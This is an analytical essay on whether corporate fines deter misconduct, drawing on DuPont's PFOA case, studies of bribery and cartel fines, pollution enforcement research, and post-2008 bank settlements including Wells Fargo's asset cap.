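| Health study and medical monitoring for residents | 2005 | about $350 million | $49 million |
| Settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for withholding information | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
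| Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |

DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, but after discounting for the delay, that was worth a little under $100 million in 1984. For shareholders, the incinerator was therefore worth building only if managers thought the chance of being caught and punished was above about 19% ($18.8 million divided by $100 million). If they had put the chance at 10%, a single payment in 2017 would have had to be about $4.1 billion to make the incinerator the cheaper choice.

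Nearly all of the limited deterrence came from private lawsuits. The two payments to regulators were worth about $2.4 million in 1984 money. If they had been the only sanctions, polluting would have been cheaper than building the incinerator, even if DuPont had been certain to pay them.

DuPont's decision was much harder to defend than Ford's position on the rollover rule. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution caused at least $369 million of harm in 1984 money, about twenty times the cost of the incinerator. They count only six diseases among 70,000 people near the plant and leave out environmental damage. Most of the harm is loss of life, which they value at $3.6 million per death. That is about $1.5 million in the 1973 money of Ford's memo, more than enough to reverse the memo's conclusion. A company that counted harm in full, as Grush and Saunby did, and used a similar value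 of life would have built the incinerator.

### How likely did punishment seem?

The documents contain no estimate of the probability that DuPont would be caught, so Shapira and Zingales have to argue that managers would have put it below 19%. Chemical companies reported very little at the time. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, the industry sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. The law also presumed that chemicals in use before 1976, including PFOA, were safe. The EPA could not restrict them without evidence of a substantial risk, and most of that evidence was in the companies' own files.

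Shapira and Zingales also list four lucky events that led to DuPont's payments. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's staff had written unguarded emails without realising the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a dangerous substance claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the lawyers spent settlement money on a study of 65,000 people instead of sharing it out. If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the probability of all four would be about 6%.

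This argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any chain of events seems unlikely when broken into steps afterwards. A different lawyer, a leak from an employee or a lawsuit in another state might also have exposed DuPont, so its overall chance of being caught must have been higher than its chance of being caught this way. The evidence on reporting to the EPA is a better reason to think that managers felt safe.

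The 19% threshold is also uncertain. The $18.8 million assumes that the incinerator would run forever. Running it only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, would have cost about $15 million, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. Shapira and Zingales's appendix mentions a 13.5% interest rate on longer-term government debt, and at that rate the threshold would be about 27%. Their calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every later payment, although DuPont had already been emitting PFOA for 33 years. Residents could have sued over that earlier pollution anyway, so the incinerator would have saved the company less than $100 million, and the threshold should be higher. Two of these three corrections make polluting look even more profitable.

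It is less clear that the managers made any such calculation. DuPont's staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they expected large claims if the facts came out. But no one seems to have put a figure on those claims in 1984, and Shapira and Zingales assume that managers foresaw what DuPont would eventually pay. The memo on the 1984 meeting left out important findings and recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show that senior managers consciously chose to harm people. The executives may have weighed the cost of the incinerator against a danger they had persuaded themselves was small. In that case, a larger penalty would have worked only if it had made them look harder at the evidence.

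DuPont is a single case, which Shapira and Zingales chose partly because a respected company with money to spend on safety seemed unlikely to behave this way. The documents are public because the lawsuits against DuPont succeeded. Companies that made the same choice and were never sued have left no comparable files, so nobody can tell from cases like this one how often polluting is profitable.

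## Fines compared with firms' size and gains, and whether they change conduct

Researchers can rarely compare what a company paid with what it would have cost to obey the law, as they could with DuPont. It is much easier to compare penalties with a company's revenue and market value (the total price of its shares), which are usually public.

### Penalties and company size

Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, made this comparison for listed companies that US federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018. They merged cases about the same conduct and traced subsidiaries to their owners, which reduced 384 prosecutions to 272 parent companies, 51 of which had been prosecuted more than once. Their penalty totals include fines, repayments to victims, forfeited profits and payments in parallel civil cases.

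| | One-time offenders (221) | Repeat offenders (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | $122 million | $256 million |
| Average annual revenue | $26.0 billion | $62.8 billion |
| Average market value | $21.3 billion | $90.3 billion |
| Penalty as a share of revenue, averaged over companies | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Penalty as a share of market value, averaged over companies | 19.67% | 0.42% |
| Average penalty divided by average revenue | 0.47% | 0.41% |
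| Average penalty divided by average market value | 0.57% | 0.28% |

The first five rows come from Lund and Sarin, and the last two come from dividing figures in the first three. On their measure, one-time offenders paid about 35 times as much relative to revenue as repeat offenders. But that measure averages each company's percentage, so a tiny company with a ruinous penalty counts as much as a global bank. In a 2020 draft of the article, the 19.28% figure has a standard deviation of 191 percentage points, so a few extreme cases must dominate it. A single company that paid 28 times its annual revenue could produce that spread and would account for two thirds of the average.

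Dividing the average penalty by the average revenue gives large companies more weight, and the gap almost disappears. Relative to market value, repeat offenders still paid about half as much as the others. Large companies probably do pay less relative to their size, but by a factor closer to two than to 35. Lund and Sarin also compared penalties with assets and found an 80-fold gap. Assets are a poor measure of size here, because a bank's loans count as assets, and half of the 38 repeat offenders that the campaign group Public Citizen identified in 2019 were banks or other financial companies.

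Large companies also have more chances to offend, which can by itself produce a wide gap in repeat offending. Suppose every business unit in the country independently has a 5% chance of being prosecuted over some period. Among companies prosecuted at least once, about 3% of those with two units will be repeat offenders, compared with about 21% of those with ten, even though every unit behaves the same way. Lund and Sarin accept this point, and also that prosecutors may prefer famous targets. They reply that the much lighter penalties on large companies still suggest that the first penalty was too small to deter. This reply is much weaker if the penalties were only somewhat lighter.

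A second prosecution also does not always mean that a company offended again after its first penalty. A company that settled with prosecutors in 2012 and again in 2015 counts as a repeat offender even if the conduct in both cases had ended by 2010.

The 2020 draft opens with PG&E, a California utility. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people, and a court later imposed the maximum criminal fine of $3 million. Less than two years after the sentence, PG&E's power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people. A $3 million fine could hardly have mattered to a company that large. But the wildfire left PG&E with an estimated $30 billion in liabilities, which drove it to seek bankruptcy protection. The prospect of such a loss had not prevented the fire either, so the small fine can't be the whole explanation.

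### Counting reports instead of crimes

The US government publishes regular statistics on robbery and burglary but not on corporate crime, so Lund and Sarin used three substitutes. The first was the reports of suspicious activity by insiders that banks and other financial firms must file with the Treasury. The others were complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. All three rose during the 2010s, except for complaints about mortgages. Over a similar period, prosecutors brought fewer cases against companies, rarely charged individuals and, until 2018, collected larger fines. Lund and Sarin concluded that large but occasional fines were probably failing to deter corporate crime.

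However, all three series count reports, which can rise for other reasons. The whistleblower programme started only in 2011 and pays successful informants 10% to 30% of what the regulator recovers in larger cases, so more people were bound to hear of it. Banks were more nervous about their regulators after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies closed 82% of the consumer complaints with only an explanation and gave the customer money or some other relief in 17%.

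Lund and Sarin answer that mortgage complaints fell after 2016, which would not have happened if consumers were simply learning that the complaints database existed. This is a fair point, though they concede that fewer people may also have been falling behind on their mortgages. Their examples of complaints that track real misconduct are less persuasive, because in both cases customers seem to have been responding to the news. Credit card complaints about Wells Fargo nearly doubled in the last three months of 2016, but the bank had opened the fake accounts between 2011 and 2015, and its chief executive had testified about them in September 2016. Student loan complaints jumped in early 2017, just after the CFPB sued Navient, the largest student loan company.

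Even a perfect count of corporate crime could show that crime rose while penalties rose, but not whether the companies that paid small penalties were the ones that kept offending.

### Penalties and gains

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, estimated the gains directly. They examined all 143 enforcement actions that US authorities brought between 1978 and May 2013 against listed companies for bribing foreign officials. Bribery suits this kind of study because companies often pay bribes to win particular contracts, whose value researchers can estimate. In 62 cases, Karpoff and his co-authors could also measure how the company's share price moved when it announced the project.

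On average, the bribe secured a benefit worth 3.3% of the company's market value. Officials received 17.8% of that benefit, which left the company with a gain of about 2.7% of its market value. A company that was caught lost 5.1% of its market value, mostly in fines, legal fees and other direct costs. Karpoff and his colleagues put the chance of being caught at 6.4%, so the expected cost was only about 0.3% of market value, and the expected profit from paying a bribe was roughly 2.4%.

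These penalties were large relative to company size. The direct costs alone averaged 3.3% of market value, about eight times the 0.42% that repeat offenders paid in Lund and Sarin's data. They were still too small to cancel the gain, because the authorities caught so few companies. That would have required either a total cost 8.3 times higher, or about 42% of market value, or a 52.8% chance of detection.

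The 5.1% average combines two groups with very different results. Thirteen of the companies faced financial fraud charges at the same time and lost far more. The rest, which made up most of the sample, ended up about 0.4% of their market value ahead on average after the authorities had caught and punished them. Their penalties were, on average, too small to take back the gain.

The 6.4% chance of detection is the least certain of these figures, because nobody can count the companies that paid bribes and were never caught. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that 22.9% of listed companies with foreign sales had paid bribes at some time, based on traits the punished companies shared, such as size, industry and the level of corruption in the countries where they worked. That estimate may include companies that never paid a bribe, in which case the true chance of detection was higher. It was probably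 also higher in later years, because most of the enforcement actions came in the final decade of the sample. However, the chance of detection would have to be more than eight times the estimate to make bribery unprofitable.

A more serious doubt is that the gain may be overstated, because some of these companies might have won their contracts without a bribe. If half of them would have, and the bribes cost the same, the average gain would fall from 2.7% to about 1.1%, which is still much larger than the expected cost of 0.3%.

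There is less evidence from Europe. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2023), in *Corporate criminals in a market context*, reviewed 50 cases of bribery, money laundering and breaches of competition law from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Authorities in these countries publish too little for a thorough statistical study. In the cases that included the relevant information, Auriol and colleagues saw no connection between the size of the market and the size of the sanction.

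A penalty should depend on the size of the market because the harm does. In one example from Auriol and colleagues, several firms with different costs compete for a public contract. Four honest bidders bring the expected price down to 40% of the maximum, but a firm that bribes the official in charge to skip the competition can charge the maximum. The loss to taxpayers grows in proportion to the contract, so a penalty that is adequate for a small contract will be far too low for one ten times the size. However, a sample of 50 cases with missing information could easily fail to show a real link between penalties and market size. Auriol and colleagues also expected governments to be lenient towards crimes whose victims live abroad, and their cases gave this some support.

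### The dispute over cartel fines

Competition fines were the most predictable in their sample, because detailed rules set out how the authorities calculate them. Whether those fines are large enough is still disputed. Wouter Wils, a European Commission official and academic, argued that a fine would have to exceed a year's sales of the product concerned to deter a cartel. If a cartel adds 5% of sales to its members' profits each year for five years, the total gain is 25% of a year's sales. With a one-in-six chance of punishment, the fine would have to be six times that gain, or 150% of a year's sales, to cancel it.

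The economist Marie-Laure Allain and her co-authors objected that this kind of calculation treats a cartel as a single gamble, although its members risk detection every year. If the chance of detection is one in six each year, the authorities have about a 60% chance of catching the cartel within five years. The fine needed to deter the cartel then falls to about 42% of a year's sales, and lower still after allowing for the profits that members lose when the cartel ends early. Allain and her co-authors concluded that some of the fines the European Commission had already imposed were high enough to deter.

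The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what the probability measures, and no one can observe the probability directly. Both answers depend just as much on the profit figure, and they double if a cartel adds 10% of sales to profits instead of 5%.

EU law limits competition fines to 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In cartel cases, at least, such a cap protects small specialists more than very large, diversified firms. A company that sells only the cartel's product could not be fined 42% of a year's sales, let alone 150%. A conglomerate that earns 5% of its revenue from the product could be fined 150% of those sales, because that would be only 7.5% of its total revenue.

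### How a manager's pay can undo a fine

One would expect even an inadequate fine to reduce misconduct somewhat. In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (2025, version dated May 2026), Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer use a mathematical model with invented numbers to show how a company's pay policy can cancel part of that effect.

In the model, a manager divides effort between a useful activity (b) and a harmful one (h), both of which make money for the company. The company's profit is

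4√b + 3√h − fine,

where b and h are shares of the manager's capacity and cannot add up to more than 1. The harm to the public is 15√h. The square roots mean that each activity brings in less and less as it grows, so the most profitable choice is a mixture of both. The manager dislikes work, so the company offers a share of its profits that is just large enough to bring out full effort.

Without a fine, the harmful activity takes up 36% of the manager's capacity, earns the company 1.8 of its total profit of 5 and causes harm of 9. If the government fined the company 0.4 out of every 3 that the activity earns, and the manager's pay stayed the same, harm would fall to about 7.7. But the fine also makes effort less rewarding, so the manager would leave some capacity unused. The company responds by raising the manager's share of profits from 0.40% to 0.42%, which increases harm to 8.2 and undoes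 about a third of the fine's effect.

This can happen even if the directors do not want the manager to break the law, because they would make the same change if they noticed only that the manager was working less. The change does not help the company once the fine takes all of the gain, because the harmful activity then earns nothing and the manager drops it. The model assumes that the authorities detect every violation. If they detect only a fraction p of violations, the fine has to be multiplied by 1/p.

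A stricter limit can also increase harm when the fine is too low. Suppose the company pays a flat fine of 0.25 whenever its harmful activity exceeds a legal limit. If the limit is 11% of capacity, the company complies, because breaking it would add only 0.23 to profits before the fine. If the government tightens the limit to 5%, complying would reduce profits by 0.43, so the company pays the fine and goes back to 36%, and harm rises from 5 to 9. Like Stigler's thief, the company has no reason to hold back once it is going to pay the full penalty.

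Admati and colleagues also question the discounts that prosecutors offer to companies with compliance programmes. In a multi-year version of the model, the authorities have a 40% chance of catching the company each year. A programme raises the chance to 60%, and in return the company gets 40% off its fine.

| Fine on every 3 the harmful activity earns | Expected harm without a programme | With a voluntary programme and a discount | With a compulsory programme and no discount |
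|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |

When the fine is 2, the discount does more harm than good. The authorities catch the company sooner, but until then it breaks the law nearly three times as much because it expects to pay less. When the fine is only 1, the discount reduces harm, although doubling the fine would reduce it much further. Much of the disagreement arises because Arlen and Kraakman's case for discounts assumed a penalty high enough to deter, while Admati and colleagues assume one that is too low.

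It is unclear how often boards adjust pay in this way. The model assumes that a board knows how profitable the misconduct is and can precisely adjust one manager's contract, but a large company has many layers of managers. Still, some companies do seem to be in the position the model describes. Atkinson estimated in a separate 2023 article that the largest violations of the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, remain profitable after fines.

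### What firms do after a fine

Research on whether fines change conduct has focused on pollution, partly because the violations are easier to see. US power plants, for example, must report their hourly emissions of key pollutants, so researchers can compare a plant's record before and after a fine, which is nearly impossible with bribery.

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. They found that after a state fined one mill, violations fell sharply the following year, almost as much at other mills in the state as at the fined one. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The fine presumably showed the other mills that the regulator was willing to punish. Most of the benefit came from mills that had not been fined, so a study of only the fined mill would have missed it.

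Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan asked companies in several American industries what they knew about penalties on others. Fewer than half recognised the severe case the researchers asked about. But most could name some penalty on another firm, and most said they had done something about their own compliance as a result, though managers may exaggerate how conscientious they are when a researcher asks. Thornton and her colleagues thought that most of the companies already intended to comply, and that hearing about a penalty mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors were not getting away with cheating, rather than frightening them. This kind of deterrence may have little effect on a company that has decided to break the law because it is profitable.

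Natalie Schell-Busey and her colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies of corporate deterrence in a meta-analysis. Punishment alone did not have a consistent effect. Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with advice and penalties, had the most reliable effects. The earlier studies covered very different kinds of violation, so their average is a poor guide to any one kind. Studies of punishment also tend to underestimate its effect, because regulators usually punish the firms that were already behaving worst.

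Fines may also have the unintended effect of encouraging mergers. Auriol and colleagues found more mergers in sectors where competition authorities had fined firms. Companies that can no longer fix prices together may merge instead, which can also hurt customers. But cartels tend to form in industries with few competitors, which may attract mergers for other reasons, so the fines may not be the cause.

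### Certainty, severity and escalation

Karpoff and colleagues' estimates can't show whether companies respond more to the chance of punishment or to its size, because the expected penalty combines the two. The paper mill results are better evidence that the chance of punishment matters. The fine on one mill probably made the others think the state was more likely to fine them, though the legal maximum they faced stayed the same. The mills seem to have cared about the money as well, since sanctions without a fine had no visible effect.

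Certainty also matters for programmes that reward companies for reporting themselves. Auriol and colleagues conclude that a company will not monitor its staff properly unless the authorities might discover violations without its help. On this view, leniency can't replace investigators. A competition authority that waits for cartel members to confess will eventually receive fewer confessions, and applications for leniency have fallen.

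A regulator can also make a modest fine more effective by threatening a larger one for the next violation. Suppose a factory saves $200,000 a year by running without a filter, and inspectors are certain to notice. If the fine is $100,000 every year, the factory will keep paying it because it still gains $100,000 a year. If the fine is $20,000 in each of the first two years and $500,000 a year after that, the factory will install the filter before the third year. It will have paid $40,000, and the regulator will never have to collect the $500,000. The low first fine also spares companies that broke the rule by accident from a large penalty.

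Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer studied a system of this kind under the Clean Air Act. The EPA gives the worst and most persistent offenders a special status, which brings closer scrutiny and higher fines. They used enforcement records to model how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, then simulated a system that collected the same amount in fines without treating repeat offenders more harshly. Pollution damage was far higher in the simulation, though this result depends on how well the model describes plants' decisions. It is also compatible with Atkinson's finding, since a system that works on most plants may still leave the largest violations profitable.

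Escalation works only if companies expect larger fines for repeat offences, and the record gives large listed companies little reason to expect them. In Lund and Sarin's sample, repeat offenders paid an average of $223 million for the first offence and $224 million for the second. As a share of revenue, the average fell from 0.61% to 0.55%, and to 0.41% for the third and later offences. These differences are small compared with the variation between cases, so they don't prove that prosecutors became more lenient, but the averages don't show the steep increase that escalation requires. Prosecutors also installed an outside monitor at 12 of the 51 companies after the first offence and at only two after the second.

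### From paper mills to very large firms

Some of the pollution results should apply to very large companies. A company with 50 factories still decides factory by factory whether to install a filter, comparing the fine with the filter's cost. If detection is nearly certain and the fine exceeds that cost, the company's size makes no difference. Many paper mills belong to large companies, and the fines on them seem to have worked.

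The results are harder to apply when the violation is concealed. Water pollution leaves a record that inspectors can check, whereas Karpoff and colleagues estimated that the authorities catch about one bribing company in sixteen. Alexander Dyck and two co-authors, cited by Admati and colleagues, estimated that only a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light. At those rates, a fine has to be about sixteen times the gain to deter bribery and three times the gain to deter fraud. A fine that is small relative to the gain will fail in both cases, even if it rises with each offence.

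The gain may also be much larger when senior managers choose the violation as a strategy. Escalating penalties can deter such a violation only if the later penalties exceed the gain, and a legal maximum may keep them well below it. A company can earn most of the gain before the regulator reaches the second step. In the filter example, the factory earned $400,000 in two years and paid $40,000. That is tolerable for a filter, but not if the damage in those two years is severe or permanent.

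A regulator may find it harder to make a credible threat against a very large company. Auriol and colleagues point out that a heavy sanction can weaken competition in a market with few firms, and that governments may want to protect domestic companies. The effect on other mills that Shimshack and Ward found also depends on the regulator overseeing many similar plants. In an industry with three or four very large companies, each can argue that its case is different, and if one is fined, the others may learn little about how the regulator will treat them.

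## Bank settlements since 2008 and the cap on growth

Since the 2008 financial crisis, US authorities have punished most of the country's few very large banks more than once. Some of the sums were the largest that the Justice Department had ever obtained from a single company. A regulator also forbade Wells Fargo to grow, which by one estimate cost the bank several times as much as its fines.

### The mortgage settlements

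Before the crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, who received the borrowers' repayments. The banks often knew many of the loans were worse than they had told investors. At Merrill Lynch, a securities firm that now belongs to Bank of America, as many as 55% of the loans in one bundle had serious defects, according to the Justice Department. JPMorgan settled federal and state claims over such securities in November 2013, and Bank of America in August 2014.

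| | JPMorgan, 2013 | Bank of America, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline penalty | $13 billion | $16.65 billion |
| Civil penalty within that total | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Relief for homeowners and communities | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Profit that year | $17.9 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Headline penalty as a share of profit | 73% | 344% |
| Civil penalty as a share of profit | 11% | 103% |

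Most of the remaining money went to federal agencies and states that had claims against the banks, and the relief for homeowners could cost a bank less than its face value. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operation* reported the profits after legal costs, which makes Bank of America's percentages too high. Without its $10 billion of legal expenses in 2014, the bank would have made about $17 billion before tax, roughly the size of the settlement.

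Attorney General Eric Holder said that the Bank of America settlement went "far beyond" the cost of doing business. Checking that claim requires knowing what the bank earned from the securities, and the Justice Department didn't publish an estimate for either bank. Officials spoke of billions of dollars in investor losses but gave no total. If managers in 2006 had seen a one-in-four chance of punishment, a $13 billion penalty would have offset a gain of only $3.25 billion.

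The settlements were still large by most other standards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of America sees profits fall by double digits* put Bank of America's fines and settlements since 2010 at no less than $70 billion. The bank's profits from 2010 to 2014 totaled less than $20 billion, and its market value at the end of 2011 was $59 billion. It is unlikely that the bank treated $70 billion as a routine expense.

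But much of the misconduct took place at companies that the two banks had bought. JPMorgan's settlement also covered Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Bank of America's covered Merrill Lynch and the mortgage lender Countrywide. The buyers' shareholders paid penalties over loans that other companies' managers had sold years before, and those managers had already collected their salaries and bonuses. Banks may respond to such penalties by inspecting companies more carefully before buying them, but the penalties are much less likely to deter the people selling bad loans.

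### Share prices and executive pay

JPMorgan's shares rose by 33% in 2013, the year of its record settlement. This probably had more to do with the recovery of bank shares in general, since Bank of America's shares rose by 34% in the same year. Even so, critics often cite such rises as proof that investors were not concerned about the fine. In 2014, when Bank of America reached its own record settlement, its shares rose by 15%.

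The boards' decisions on pay are better evidence, because a board can respond directly to what its chief executive has done.

| Chief executive | Pay for 2013 | Pay for 2014 | Pay for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan | $20 million | $20 million | $27 million |
| Brian Moynihan, Bank of America | $14 million | $13 million | $16 million |
| Michael Corbat, Citigroup | about $14.4 million | $13 million | about $16.5 million |

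CNNMoney's *JPMorgan's Dimon gets 74% pay hike despite legal woes* (2014) reports that the bank's board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 by about half, to $11.5 million, after a London trader lost the bank nearly $6 billion. In 2013 the bank paid an estimated $18.6 billion in fines and settlements, and the board raised his pay to $20 million, partly because of his efforts to resolve the bank's legal problems.

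The Fiscal Times reported that Bank of America cut CEO Brian Moynihan's pay by 7%, or $1 million, for 2014, when settlements helped reduce the year's profit by 58%. His pay rose by $3 million the following year, according to Fortune's *Bank of America CEO Brian Moynihan’s Pay Rises 23% to $16 million* (2016). Citigroup cut CEO Michael Corbat's pay to $13 million for 2014, according to Fortune's *Citigroup has cut CEO Michael Corbat’s pay — to $13 million* (2015). His pay also rose in 2015, the year the bank's main unit agreed to plead guilty to a crime.

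These boards' decisions are defensible, since the mortgage securities dated from before 2009 and a board would have had little reason to punish Moynihan for Countrywide's loans. But executives elsewhere in the industry would have learned that a chief executive's pay recovers quickly after a settlement, especially if the misconduct took years to come to light.

### The currency cases and two broken agreements

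From December 2007 to January 2013, traders at Citicorp, JPMorgan, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland used a private chat room to manipulate the dollar-euro exchange rate. They called themselves "The Cartel". They coordinated their trading at the times of day when outside firms used trades to set benchmark rates, which determined the price of many large customers' orders.

In 2015 the four banks agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal fines, according to the Justice Department's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent-Level Guilty Pleas*. A fifth, the Swiss bank UBS, agreed to plead guilty to manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Regulators' fines brought the total for the five banks' conduct in the currency market to nearly $9 billion. JPMorgan's criminal fine was $550 million, about 2% of its profit for 2015. The Justice Department said each fine was proportional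 to the bank's part in the conspiracy but didn't say how much any bank had earned.

On the day of the announcement, JPMorgan's shares fell by 0.5% and Citigroup's by 0.8%, while Barclays gained 3.4% and UBS 3.9%, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A one-day change measures how far the news differed from what investors expected, so a bank's shares can rise even if the fine hurts it. Investors also had little reason to fear the criminal convictions. The banks had been negotiating exemptions from the rules that a guilty plea could trigger, and the stock market regulator granted some of them, according to Trade Arabia's *Global banks admit guilt in FX probe, fined $6bn*.

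Barclays and UBS both signed non-prosecution agreements over LIBOR in 2012, so their later behavior is an unusually direct test of whether a sanction changes conduct. Barclays signed in June, and its traders were still taking part in the currency conspiracy in August. Two months is a short time for a penalty to change conduct on every trading desk, so this is weak evidence that the penalty failed.

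UBS is a much worse case. After it signed its agreement in December 2012, its staff added hidden charges to customers' currency trades, and some used hand signals so that customers on the telephone would not find out. Despite its improved controls, UBS detected none of this until a press article pointed to possible misconduct in the currency markets. The bank already had three recent criminal settlements. For the broken agreements, Barclays paid an extra $60 million, and UBS pleaded guilty and paid $203 million. Neither sum was a steep enough increase to make a threat against repeat offenders credible.

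### Wells Fargo's first penalty and the order that followed

The 2016 penalties for Wells Fargo's fake accounts totaled $185 million, or roughly $90 for each of the more than 2 million accounts. The bank also had to refund the customers, and it had fired 5,300 employees, according to NAFCU's *Wells Fargo to pay $185M; 5,300 fired* (2016). An account its owner doesn't know about can't earn much in fees, so the penalty may well have exceeded the direct gain. The bank's larger gain was probably the impression of rapid growth, which is hard to value.

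Further abuses came to light, including charges to hundreds of thousands of car buyers for insurance they did not need. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, which for a bank are mainly loans and securities. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, but once it reached the limit, it could add loans only by reducing other assets. The limit applied to an average of total assets, so a brief excess was not a breach.

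The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) attributed the abuses to a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk, so a limit on growth suited the offence. Every director had to sign the order imposing the limit, and the bank agreed to replace four of them by the end of the year. Before the limit could be lifted, the bank had to submit plans for better oversight and risk management, carry them out, and pay an independent reviewer to check them.

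Wells Fargo expected the Federal Reserve's cap on its growth to last less than a year. It told investors that the cap would reduce its 2018 pre-tax profit by $300 million to $400 million (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Hobbled By The Fed, $400M In Profits At Risk*). Tim Sloan, then chief executive, postponed the expected removal date and later resigned, after which the bank stopped predicting one. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations into the same sales practices, but the cap stayed in place. The Federal Reserve removed it in June 2025, after seven years and four months.

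### What seven years without growth cost

The annual cost of a cap starts small and grows, because the bank falls further behind the size it would have reached. Suppose a bank with $1.95 trillion in assets would have grown by 5% a year without the cap and earns 1% a year on its assets. It loses about $1 billion in profit in the first year, a total of about $3 billion after two years, and about $30 billion after seven.

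These invented rates give results close to the published estimates. In 2020, two and a half years into the cap, Bloomberg estimated that the bank had missed out on about $4 billion (InvestmentNews, *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*, 2020). By 2025 the figure was more than $36 billion (Levitt, *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*). That is nearly 200 times the 2016 penalties and more than four times the $8 billion that Mattera and Standaert give as the total cost of the fake accounts. A later Bloomberg estimate was $39 billion.

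The 2020 estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would have grown as fast as the average bank, as Banking Dive explains. Other large banks' assets rose by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. But a bank that had just fired thousands of employees for inventing accounts might have lost customers even without the cap. The cap also did not always restrict the bank. In 2023 Charlie Scharf, Sloan's successor, called it "not a material limitation" for the moment because customers were not asking for many loans, though he expected it to matter again.

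A more basic problem is that forgone profit overstates the loss, because a bank needs its shareholders' money to grow and they could have invested that money elsewhere. If adding $100 billion of assets takes $10 billion of shareholders' money and earns $1 billion a year, but the shareholders could have earned $800 million elsewhere, they have lost only $200 million. On these invented figures, $36 billion of missed profit would be a true loss of about $7 billion, a little less than the bank paid over the fake accounts. The estimates also leave out what the bank spent on improving its controls, which would make the loss larger. I would trust the claim that the cap hurt at least as much as the fines, but not the ratio of four to one.

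Managers probably felt the difference more than these sums suggest. A bank can pay a fine, report a bad quarter and move on, whereas the cap affected lending and deposit decisions for years, and the bank could end it only by satisfying the regulator. The regulator also didn't have to estimate what the bank had gained from its misconduct.

### Whether the bank changed

The Federal Reserve (2025) concluded from its own assessment and the outside reviews that Wells Fargo had met every condition for removing the cap. It kept the rest of the 2018 order in force until March 2026. The bank then had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

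Representative Maxine Waters and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, disagreed with the decision to lift the cap. In a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, they cited more recent trouble, including charges in January 2025 over how two of the bank's advisory firms handled clients' idle cash. They concluded that the cap had not been enough and that the Federal Reserve should break up the bank. In an earlier letter, Warren counted five violations of money-laundering rules in ten years.

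That count goes back to 2014, so it includes at least one violation from before the cap, and a bank of this size would probably have some violations however well it was run. But the end of the consent orders is not independent proof of good conduct, since a more lenient regulator would have closed them sooner. There is fairly good evidence that Wells Fargo built the better oversight and controls that the Federal Reserve's order required. It is much harder to know whether the bank now breaks fewer rules than it would have after another large fine.

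### TD Bank and the limits of a cap

In 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty over its weak defences against money laundering, agreed to pay about $3 billion and accepted a limit on its US assets. US authorities imposed the financial penalties and the cap together, whereas at Wells Fargo the cap came 17 months after the first penalties.

TD's cap leaves its parent free to expand in Canada and elsewhere, so it should hurt less than a cap on the whole group. The harm also depends on how fast the bank would have grown, since a cap barely affects a firm that is already shrinking but can severely harm one that expects to double in size. Customers may suffer too, because a bank that can't expand is a weaker competitor.

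Banks' growth is unusually easy to cap because they already report their total assets to regulators every quarter under detailed rules. A regulator that wanted to cap an AI developer's growth would first have to decide what to measure.

### An expense, or a reason to change?

These cases can be read as evidence that fines did not deter banks. JPMorgan made a record profit of $21.8 billion in 2014, a year after its settlement, Dimon's pay more than recovered, and UBS broke the law again almost immediately after promising not to. The cases can also be read as evidence that fines, together with stricter rules and direct limits, made banks more careful. From 2010 to 2014, Bank of America increased its shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses, from 10.1% to 11.6% of its assets while paying tens of billions of dollars in settlements. Several large banks also reduced or stopped their bond trading.

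Much of this second set of changes probably came from the rules. The Christian Science Monitor attributed the decline in trading to new regulations that discouraged risk, not to fines. Bank of America's legal expenses also fell, from $2.3 billion in the last quarter of 2013 to $393 million a year later, but settling old cases lowers a bank's legal bills whether or not the bank behaves better.

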